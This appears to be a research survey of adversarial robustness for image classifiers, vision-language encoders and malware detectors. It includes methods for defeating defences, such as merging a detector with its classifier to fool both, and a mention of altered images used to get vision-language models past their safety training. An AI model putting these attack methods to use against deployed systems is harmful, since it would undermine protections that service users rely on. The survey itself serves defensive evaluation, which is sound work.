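"Fast is better than free" says single-step training is as effective as PGD training. In the paper's table, single-step training scores 4.6 points lower but takes less than a fifth of the time, which is still a worthwhile trade-off for many purposes. Formal verification also confirmed the robustness, at least on a small digit classifier, proving 96.8% accuracy for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training at a perturbation budget of 0.1.

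The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Training appears normal until accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to 0%. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) describes this happening within a single epoch. The collapse does not show in clean accuracy, and one of the two collapsed networks has the highest clean accuracy in the table.

Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that without one, the network is trained only on pixels moved by the full budget or not at all, and never learns about the changes in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller, so the network is closer to linear over the step. It also shows that a random start doesn't prevent collapse at larger budgets. *Towards Understanding Fast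 Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit to recovery after a collapse. In the paper's main test, the researchers removed the random start and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network stayed robust through several collapses, while ordinary single-step training with a random start broke down after about 15,000 batches.

A multi-step attack reveals the collapse, whatever its cause. Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped training when it dropped. This gave 38.9% and 40.4% robust accuracy in the two settings that had failed, still less than a good setting gives. According to *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, some of the more elaborate remedies take as long as multi-step training. In those cases there is little reason to use a single step. Single-step training seems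 most useful for trying out settings, or for models too large for anything else. A defender who has enough compute to train the final model with PGD should do so.

### TRADES and gradient masking

The basic objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed one that does, called TRADES. In its usual form, training minimises the average of

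L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where f(x) is the set of probabilities the model gives for image x, and KL measures how far two such sets differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the model if a small change can alter its answer, whether or not that answer was right. The weight β sets the balance.

The two terms correspond to the two ways a model can fail under attack. Either it gets the clean image wrong, or it gets it right but the image is close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push it across. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the correct label alternates along a line, in stripes as wide as the attacker's budget. A classifier that labels every clean input correctly fails on every attacked one, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without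 an attack. A very small β leads to the first classifier and a very large β to the second.

Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5 for convolutional networks. Wu, Song and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that the best value depends on the architecture. When they raised β from 2 to 6 for a vision transformer, the extra weight on robustness lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and did not improve accuracy under AutoAttack, which went from 71.2% to 70.7%.

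TRADES may not be more robust than the basic method either. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, compared the two using the same architecture and attack, and took the best version of the network from each training run. Basic PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, against the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES. The main reason to choose TRADES is the control it gives over the balance between robustness and accuracy on clean inputs.

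A low β risks gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks that differed only in random seed on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. One network scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, which is a normal gap. Another scored 28.7% under PGD and 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses only queries, reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2% by itself. A defender who chose between the two by PGD accuracy would have picked the less robust network.

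With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, masking appeared in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3, and none at β = 6. At β = 3, raising the batch size to 512 prevented masking, as did cutting the learning rate to 0.01, even with a batch size of 128. On CIFAR-10, masking was less common. Masking is unlikely to explain Wu and colleagues' good results at β = 2, because AutoAttack includes the query attack that exposes it.

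Li and colleagues found two warning signs during training. In some epochs, accuracy on attacked training images rose above accuracy on clean ones, which means the attack was helping the model. The other sign is a jump in a number called FOSC. For an attacked image x′ where the loss has gradient g, it is

FOSC = max over allowed images x″ of (x″ − x′) · g

FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget if the gradient stayed the same. It is close to zero when PGD has converged, and a large value means that the attack stopped too early. Some runs recovered without intervention. For the others, Li and colleagues recommend adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs whenever FOSC passes a threshold.

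### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Adversarial training can overfit if it runs too long. In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely harms accuracy on new images, so people usually train for as long as they can. When Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images kept improving, so this overfitting can be detected only on images held out from training. TRADES also overfits, with robust accuracy falling from 55.9% to 49.4%.

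The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that does best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this and reached 53.1% with a smaller network, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by choosing the version with the test set itself. They also tried penalties on large weights, blanking out parts of each image, and blending pairs of images, but none of these did better than early stopping alone. Larger networks overfitted too, but their best versions were more robust than those of smaller networks.

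More data was the only addition that clearly helped. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, and robust accuracy at the best point in training rose to 59.8%.

### Generated data, model size and compute

Diffusion models can now generate almost any number of extra training images. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in a vision transformer's training data and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40-step PGD.

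| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Vision transformers need a lot of data, so other networks may gain less. Earlier work had found that a share of 80% was best for convolutional networks. With this much data, Wu and colleagues used the final weights instead of early stopping. Training three times as long raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.3% to 72.5%, whereas longer training had made Rice and colleagues' networks worse.

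Bartoldson and colleagues studied in 2024 how far data and compute can take this approach. They ran 238 training runs with networks of different sizes and with generated images of different quantity and quality, then fitted formulas such as

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Better generated images lower E. When the images are good, the formula recommends increasing N and D at about the same rate. The previous record holder had been too large for its data. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the old one with 267 million. A defender can go smaller still, since halving the recommended size adds only about 10% to the training compute. That is a good trade for a model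 that will answer millions of queries.

The best network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.7% robust accuracy. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for the best run.

To find out why the predicted accuracy stops at 90%, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the network. Their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, assuming people would get all the other images right. With some help from GPT-4's answers, they judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its original subject. Excluding these raises the network's accuracy to 79.5%. The exact ceiling is uncertain because only three people judged the images and the formulas extrapolate to nearly a billion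 times the compute that anyone had tried. There is much better evidence that more compute alone brings slow progress.

Wu and colleagues reached 75.0% in 2025 with a large vision transformer. They report a gain of 3.9 points over an older record of 71.1%, but the gain over Bartoldson and colleagues is only 1.3 points. Both training runs processed about 500 million images. At the speeds Wu and colleagues report, their largest run would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI chips. Their smaller network reached 71.3% in under three hours, so the largest run would take about 16 times as long to score 3.7 points higher.

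Changing the network itself may take less computation. Gonçalves and colleagues added a small module that rescales the signals inside a ResNet-18, with almost no extra computation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack and from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20-step PGD. The gap between the two attacks grew from 4.8 points to 11.4, a pattern that gradient masking can produce. They tried to avoid masking by making every operation differentiable, but the module still needs testing with an attack designed for it before anyone relies on the 3-point gain under AutoAttack.

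### Starting from an existing model

A defender who already has a trained model can run the same procedure from its current weights, usually with a lower learning rate. Each batch takes as much computation as before, but the model may need far fewer of them. Ten epochs of ten-step training require as many passes as 110 epochs of ordinary training, while the 100 epochs that Gonçalves and colleagues ran from scratch require as many as 1,100. A normally trained model has to stop relying on faint patterns that used to help it, so the defender should monitor clean accuracy from the start.

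If the existing model is already robust, the defender should also use attacked images when adapting it to a new task, because ordinary fine-tuning trains only for clean accuracy and does nothing to preserve robustness. Even adversarial fine-tuning can reduce robustness. When Rice and colleagues continued training a public robust ImageNet model with the same settings, its robust accuracy at 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Fine-tuning a shared image encoder can also break the vision-language models that depend on it, as Belousov and colleagues warned when arguing for filters.

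### What to check during a run

The 2023 training recipe that Wu and colleagues adapted sets aside 1,024 images and runs 40-step PGD on them after every epoch. This check takes about 41,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, compared with 550,000 for an epoch of ten-step training on 50,000 images, so it adds around 7% to the computation. A ten-step check would add less than 2%. With about 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points. A drop of one point may therefore be chance, but a decline over several epochs after a cut in the learning rate is a good reason to stop. A defender who saves the weights from every epoch can wait to confirm the decline without losing the best model.

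Single-step training needs more frequent checks, because a collapse can happen within an epoch. A small batch of training images is enough for each check. After a collapse, the defender can return to the last good weights and continue with a smaller step or with PGD.

PGD accuracy can't rule out gradient masking. FOSC needs only one more gradient at the end of each attack, so it can be computed every epoch. A query attack may need thousands of forward passes per image, so it makes sense to save it for the few best candidates. Li and colleagues treated a network as masked when its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a testing framework that screens models with FOSC before running slower attacks, and reports that 92% of the configurations the screen flagged were masked. That figure doesn't show how many masked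 models the screen misses, so a low FOSC is not a reason to skip the query attack.

A defender who finds gradient masking should reject the trained weights, however well they score under PGD, and train again with a higher β, a larger batch or a lower learning rate. Once a version passes all the checks, the defender runs the full AutoAttack on it once, using test images that played no part in choosing it.

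## What adversarial training gains and costs, alone and with preprocessing

An adversarially trained model takes no longer to run than an undefended one, so users mainly notice the loss of clean accuracy. Papers rarely measure this loss. They report the new model's clean and robust accuracy and compare both with those of earlier robust models. A reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether adversarial training lowered it by 2 points or 10.

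### The clean cost across 186 models

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures the loss by comparing all 186 defended models on the RobustBench leaderboard with undefended ones. The losses in clean accuracy in the table are relative to undefended networks with the same or a similar architecture.

| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean cost (points) | Exact matches only |
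| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Compared with the best undefended model of any kind, the mean loss of clean accuracy rises to 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.9 on ImageNet. These figures apply to a company that can choose any model, while the matched figures are more relevant to one committed to a particular network, perhaps because its hardware can't run a larger one.

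Bunzel's matching is rough because nobody had published the undefended accuracy of the exact network for 94 of the 184 models, so Bunzel used a related network for those. For WideResNet-70-16, a common choice for adversarial training, Bunzel used the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an undefended accuracy of 95.34%. The larger network would probably have done better, so the true loss of accuracy is probably greater in those cases. Restricting the comparison to exact matches lowers the CIFAR-100 figure by 3.5 points, but leaves only ten models.

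The undefended reference accuracies also come from different training recipes. Bunzel takes 96.0% for an undefended WideResNet-28-10 from the paper that introduced the architecture, while RobustBench lists one at 94.78%. For ImageNet, Bunzel used older published weights rather than ones from an improved recipe, which makes the loss in clean accuracy look smaller.

*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives a more controlled comparison because it trained the same networks with and without adversarial training, using three sizes of a vision transformer called XCiT on ImageNet. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.4% to 82.7%, and adversarial training lowered them by about 10 points, slightly more than Bunzel's average.

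The averages also mix old and new models. The 98 CIFAR-10 models go back to 2018 and include four that AutoAttack reduces to below 2% accuracy. The ten most robust average 93.65% clean accuracy, only about 2 points below the undefended WideResNets in the comparison.

The break-even formula for preprocessing also applies to adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 7.59 points and raises it on attacked inputs by 53.44, so overall accuracy improves once attackers have altered more than 7.59 / (7.59 + 53.44), or about 12%, of all inputs. This assumes that the undefended model fails on every attacked input. For a leading network that loses 2 points of clean accuracy and has over 70% robust accuracy, the threshold is below 3%. The threshold is higher if attackers use changes that the training did not cover, because the gain is then smaller.

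### The leaderboard under adaptive attack

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, as measured by AutoAttack, has 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. It is the large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, with MeanSparse added. MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of the trained network's internal signals from their averages, on the theory that these deviations help an attacker more than they help the classifier.

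RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, partly to discourage designers from tuning defences to AutoAttack, and records the lowest robust accuracy found for each defence. For MeanSparse, that figure comes from versions of PGD that use BPDA, the technique that defeated rounding.

| Network | Alone | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
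| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three networks were at least as robust without the addition. The same was true of SODEF, which adds a different kind of block to a finished network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks that included input changes computed on the original network lowered this to 64.20%, below the original network's own score of 66.56%. A gain of one or two points from adding a component to a robust network is therefore weak evidence of added robustness until someone has attacked the component directly. This also applies to the top ImageNet result in Bunzel's comparison, a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse, because its 62.12% is an AutoAttack score.

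Bartoldson and colleagues' network without MeanSparse therefore leads the CIFAR-10 list, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The newest entries date from 2024, and the list does not include Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which reached 75.0% in 2025.

### Whether the loss of clean accuracy is inevitable

One view is that some loss of accuracy is inherent in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, gives an informal theorem that for some kinds of data, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak clues, but every robust classifier has to ignore those clues.

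An example based on work by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues shows how this can happen. The label y is +1 or −1. One input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Another 10,000 inputs are noisy, each with mean 0.03 · y and standard deviation 1. Any one of these is nearly useless on its own, but their average has mean 0.03 · y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

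An attacker who can shift every input by up to 0.06 can move the average of the noisy inputs from 0.03 · y to −0.03 · y, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The first input is still close to +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that input scores 95% with or without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for any classifier in this setting. With these numbers, a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones, and more data or a larger network would not change this.

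*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises a related explanation from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that real images also contain features that predict the label well but can be reversed by small changes.

The opposing view is that accuracy falls because of the model or the amount of data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes Preetum Nakkiran's proposal that the available classifiers are too simple. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the small boxes around them, which show how far an attacker can move each point. Separating the boxes takes a more complicated boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent.

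Results on CIFAR-10 support this second view for most of the clean accuracy that early networks lost. On the leaderboard, Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy. The current leader is 6.5 points better on clean images and almost 30 points better on attacked ones. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, generated training images raised both accuracies by about 17 points. The two figures could not have risen together if the early networks had been at an inherent limit.

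The remaining loss of clean accuracy, about 2 points for the best CIFAR-10 networks, is harder to explain. On CIFAR-100, the leading network has 75.2% clean accuracy, while Bunzel lists a smaller undefended one at 80.75%. Harder tasks with more classes may depend more on fragile features, or their training sets may still be too small. Both explanations would produce much the same results at the scales tried so far.

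Even if a loss is avoidable in principle, avoiding it may take too much computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some of the best published methods exactly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human robustness on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take 25,000 H100-class GPUs about 3,000 years.

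A different kind of network might change the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a network of simulated oscillators that reached 86.81% clean and 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without training on attacks. The robust figure would lead the leaderboard, but it comes from AutoAttack's version for randomised models. AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of other randomised defences, so the result needs confirming with PGD and averaged gradients. Raising the dimension of each oscillator from two to four increased clean accuracy to as much as 92% but reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero.

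### Attacks outside the trained budget

Training against changes of up to 8/255 per value does not guarantee protection against other kinds of change. An attacker limited to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 can put the whole change into one value, moving it by half the brightness range, about 16 times the trained limit. In the DiffPure comparison, the adversarially trained network did far worse against ℓ2 changes and bent images than against the changes it had trained on.

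Patches exceed the budget by much more. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) notes that printed patches and stickers are among the most widely used physical attacks. A 5 × 5 pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 2.4% of the image but contains 75 colour values. Changing them all from black to white gives an ℓ2 length of 8.7, more than 17 times the usual ℓ2 budget. A defender who expects patches therefore has to test on them separately.

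The size of the budget matters as well as its shape. Leaderboards test one size, but a model that leads at 8/255 may fall behind at 12/255. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the smallest change to each image that fools the model. They use these results to plot the share of images the model still gets right at every budget.

When Scionis and colleagues changed the perturbation budget from RobustBench's usual value, nearly all the defences they ranked changed places. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under ℓ2 attacks, and on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two under ℓ∞ attacks. Ranks exaggerate small differences, since neighbours on the leaderboard are often less than a point apart. Even so, a buyer choosing between two models should compare their curves over the range of attacks that seem plausible. Scionis and colleagues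 also warn that models robust to faint changes across the whole image may be much weaker when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot, which the standard leaderboards do not test.

### Vision-language models

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, the system compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, and Zhang and colleagues used public CLIP encoders to compute their attacks on commercial models.

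Without a defence, CLIP has almost no robustness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that CLIP's average accuracy across 14 datasets falls from 62.03% on clean images to 0.05% under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of only 1/255. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the image encoder on attacked images. FARE does this while keeping the encoder's output close to the original CLIP's, and its clean accuracy in the same test was 59.45%.

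The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the method and the images. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), four fine-tuned encoders averaged between 37.5% and 47.7% clean accuracy over 16 datasets, with FARE the highest. Another, TGA-ZSR, correctly classified 56.2% of attacked images in STL10 (everyday objects and animals) but only 0.5% in EuroSAT (satellite photographs). The encoders had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so their robustness carried over poorly to images unlike those in it. A company that adopts a robust encoder should therefore test it on its own kind of image.

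Keeping the new encoder close to CLIP lets a company swap it into an existing vision-language model without retraining the rest. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) argues that this approach limits robustness. The researchers took encoders that others had adversarially trained on very large sets of images and captions, then trained the LLaVA vision-language model around them. Under strong attacks, accuracy on questions about images averaged 11.7 points higher than with swapped-in encoders. Captions improved by 28 points on CIDEr, a measure of how closely they match captions written by people.

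Adversarial training of the whole vision-language model helped only when its encoder was already robust, adding another 4.3 points on questions and 1.9 on captions. When the model started from ordinary CLIP, the same training made it worse on both clean and attacked images. Malik and colleagues conclude that the language part cannot learn to compensate for fragile visual features. Their robust models also produced much less toxic text when attackers used altered images to get around safety training, although the adversarial training had not included such attacks.

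Applying random image transformations before an undefended model raised its accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. This is a grey-box result, because the attacker knew the model's weights but not the transformations. Earlier results with random transformations suggest that much of the gain would disappear against an attacker who also knew the transformations.

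A model that resists computed changes may still fail on unusual but natural images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on natural variation in classification, image segmentation and question answering, and found that robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. If a service sees far more unusual photographs than attacks, adversarial training could lower its overall reliability by more than the drop in clean accuracy on a standard test set suggests.

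### Malware detectors

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains that, because program files must still run after the attack, attackers usually edit the executable itself with operations that preserve its behaviour, and the detector's features change only as a result. The defender therefore first has to decide which changes to train on, since arbitrary changes to the features would include many that no real program could produce.

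Clean accuracy can fall quickly as a model is trained against changes to more bytes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adversarially trained a copy of Magika, a Google model that identifies file types so that a security system can send each file to the right scanner. The ordinary model had 99% clean accuracy. Training against 10-byte changes lowered this to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. In a system that handles a million files a day, the drop from 99% to 97% means 20,000 more mislabelled files a day.

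The training improved robustness against attacks that changed about 5 bytes, but attacks that changed more bytes still transferred. The paper also points out that an attacker can adversarially train a surrogate in the same way to compute better attacks, which agrees with Fenaux and colleagues' results.

The variety of attacks in training affects how far the protection extends. *REPLICANT* (2026) compared two ways of generating altered malware. One searched for a successful set of edits separately for each program. The other trained an attacker by trial and error to choose edits for any program, and collected the variants it tried. Detectors trained on the second, more varied collection were more robust to an attacker not used in training. Both kinds of training initially lowered performance on ordinary malware. As real malware changed over the following months, however, most detectors trained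 on the varied collection held up slightly better than detectors without adversarial training, so the initial drop may overstate the loss over a detector's working life.

### Why a denoiser can weaken a robust model

Cleaning an input before passing it to an adversarially trained model can make the system much less robust, even though each defence might be expected to catch what the other misses. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) found this in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*. They put three trained denoisers in front of a ResNet-18 that, on its own, had 44.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. When the attack took the denoiser into account, accuracy fell to between 16% and 19%.

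One cause is that designers usually train the denoiser to undo attacks computed on the classifier alone, so its training includes no attacks aimed at the whole system. The denoiser is also a neural network without adversarial training, and an attacker can make it amplify a small change. In one test, the average distance between attacked images and their clean originals grew from 7.51 before denoising to 18.68 after it. If that growth were spread evenly over the image, a classifier trained to withstand changes of 8/255 would receive changes of about 20/255.

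Zhou and colleagues responded with joint adversarial training, which leaves the classifier fixed and trains the denoiser as follows:

1. Compute an attack on the denoiser and classifier together, choosing the change that most alters the signals in one of the classifier's inner layers.
2. Pass the attacked image through the denoiser and then the classifier.
3. Update the denoiser to make the classifier's answer right, keep those inner signals close to their values for the clean image, and keep the cleaned picture close to the original.

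The third aim in step 3 helps the denoiser work with classifiers it was not trained with. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. The attacker used 40-step PGD at 8/255 and knew both the denoiser and the classifier.

| Preprocessor | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% |
| APE-G | 82.54% | 27.35% |
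| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% |
| Jointly trained denoiser | 83.65% | 41.65% |
| The same, with a classifier also updated during training | 82.45% | 43.89% |

Joint training repairs nearly all the damage but adds almost nothing to the classifier's own robustness. The last version gained 0.6 points under PGD, and in the earlier AutoAttack test, accuracy was 43.25% with the jointly trained denoiser and 44.10% without it. This fits the older results for Mixup Inference and thermometer encoding. A defender who adds a filter to a robust model should therefore run the same adaptive attack with and without the filter, and keep it only if it improves accuracy under that attack.

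### Combinations that recover clean accuracy

Combining defences has worked better for reducing the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. MixedNUTS runs an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on every input and mixes their predictions. It relies on the adversarially trained network usually being more confident when right than when wrong, and adjusts that confidence before mixing.

On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists MixedNUTS at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. A robust network of the same architecture, trained with the same number of generated images, reaches 75.22% and 42.66% by itself. MixedNUTS therefore gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it gained 1.9 points and lost 1.0. The robust figures come from an adaptive version of AutoAttack that its designers ran themselves, so an independent attack could lower them. MixedNUTS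 also has to run two networks for every query.

For CLIP, a simple input filter may replace part of the adversarial training. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (*What Makes VLMs Robust?*, 2026) replaced layers of an ordinary CLIP encoder with those from FARE's robust encoder, starting from the input. Replacing only the first layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 0% to 55.0% on one dataset. Also replacing the attention part of the next block raised it to 80.7%, and the remaining layers contributed little. The robust first layer had become a low-pass filter, which weakens fine detail much like a blur. On a dataset that FARE had not trained on, replacing the deeper layers gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

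Their method, R-Adapt, keeps the original CLIP weights and imitates these early changes. It blurs the input slightly and adds a fixed signal to the first block, which makes that block respond less to fine edges and textures. One version learns the signal from about 2,000 attacked images, whereas FARE uses 1.28 million. Averaged over 16 datasets, its clean accuracy was 10.8 points higher than FARE's and its robust accuracy 4.4 points higher.

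These gains suggest that much of the drop in clean accuracy in robust CLIP encoders comes from changing deep layers that did not need to change. The robust accuracy is less certain, because blurring alone has protected models mainly against attackers who did not account for it. Evaluators can easily include a Gaussian blur in the attack because it has an exact gradient. They should also try smooth perturbations that pass through the filter.

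## Detecting attacks and certifying predictions

When a filter would destroy too much of the input and nobody can retrain the model, the defender can try to detect attacked inputs and refuse to answer them. Defenders who need more than a good score against known attacks can use a certified defence, which provides a proof for individual predictions. Detection leaves some users without an answer, and certification usually either requires thousands of runs of the model or greatly reduces its accuracy.

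### How detectors look for attacks

Some detectors are separate networks trained to distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones. The defender creates the attacked images by attacking the classifier, and the detector takes as input either the image or the classifier's internal activations. A variant adds an extra class to the classifier itself, so a model that classifies the ten digits gets an eleventh class for attacked images.

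Statistical tests measure how unusual an input is. One test breaks each image down into principal components, which are patterns ranked by how much they vary among ordinary images, and flags images that contain too much of the lowest-ranked patterns. Another, kernel density estimation, flags an image if few training images of the predicted class produce similar activations in the classifier's last hidden layer.

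A detector can also disturb the input or the network and check whether the prediction changes. Feature squeezing disturbs the input by rounding its pixel values or smoothing the image. Another method runs the network about 30 times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and flags the image if the predictions vary too much. Like simple filters, these comparisons work best against attacks that stop just past a decision boundary.

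### Ten detectors against an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. All ten failed against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as digits.

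The table shows how often three of the detectors caught an unaware attacker, and how much larger a change an informed attacker needed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

| Detector | Data | Unaware attacks caught | Average ℓ2 change, without and with the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra class for attacks | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Network reading the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
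| Dropout | Digits | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about five times larger, at 1.1 |

Even with the fivefold increase, people could not see the changes to the CIFAR-10 images. The inner-layer detector had caught 99% of the simpler attacks its designers tested, which made it look far better than it was.

To attack a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one function. If D(x) is positive when the detector flags an image, the merged function has an extra class with the score

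(D(x) + 1) × (highest score of any ordinary class)

The extra class has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the image, provided the highest score among the ordinary classes is positive. The attacker can then run a standard targeted attack on the merged function, and the attack succeeds only if it fools both the classifier and the detector.

The same approach worked badly against the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner then sampled several fixed versions of the randomised network and looked for one change to the input that fooled all of them, which succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the detector worked fairly well.

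Some detectors relied on a quirk of digit images, which almost always have black borders that attacks tended to brighten slightly. This brightening accounted for the difference in principal components on digits, and there was no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. Kernel density estimation also failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of attacked images looked more typical of their predicted class than the originals did of theirs.

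### Turning a detector into a classifier

Although a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an input, Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is easier than classification by at most a factor of two in the perturbation budget, if computation is unlimited.

Suppose a detector is robust on a clean image x at budget ε. This means that it labels x correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. (Rejecting x itself counts as an error, because otherwise a detector could score perfectly by rejecting everything.) Tramèr builds a classifier from it that withstands any attack of size up to ε/2:

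1. Run the detector on the received image. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within ε/2 of the received image for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always has a valid result, because the clean image lies within ε/2 of the received one and the detector accepts it. Any other image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image, so if the detector accepts it, the label is right.

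The search makes this impractical. For a CIFAR-10 detector with a budget of 8/255, each of the image's 3,072 values can take nine levels within 4 of its received value. That gives 9³⁰⁷² images to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits, and there is no reliable shortcut for a deep network.

The construction is still useful for checking whether a detector's claimed results are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector's reported results implied 75% robust accuracy against changes of ℓ2 length 2.9. By Tramèr's theorem, this would yield a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at length 1.45, where the best classifier of the time had 30%. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier better than any that existed. One of these was feature squeezing, whose results implied 67% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 54% for the best classifier at half the perturbation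 size. Most of the 14 had not been tested against an adaptive attack.

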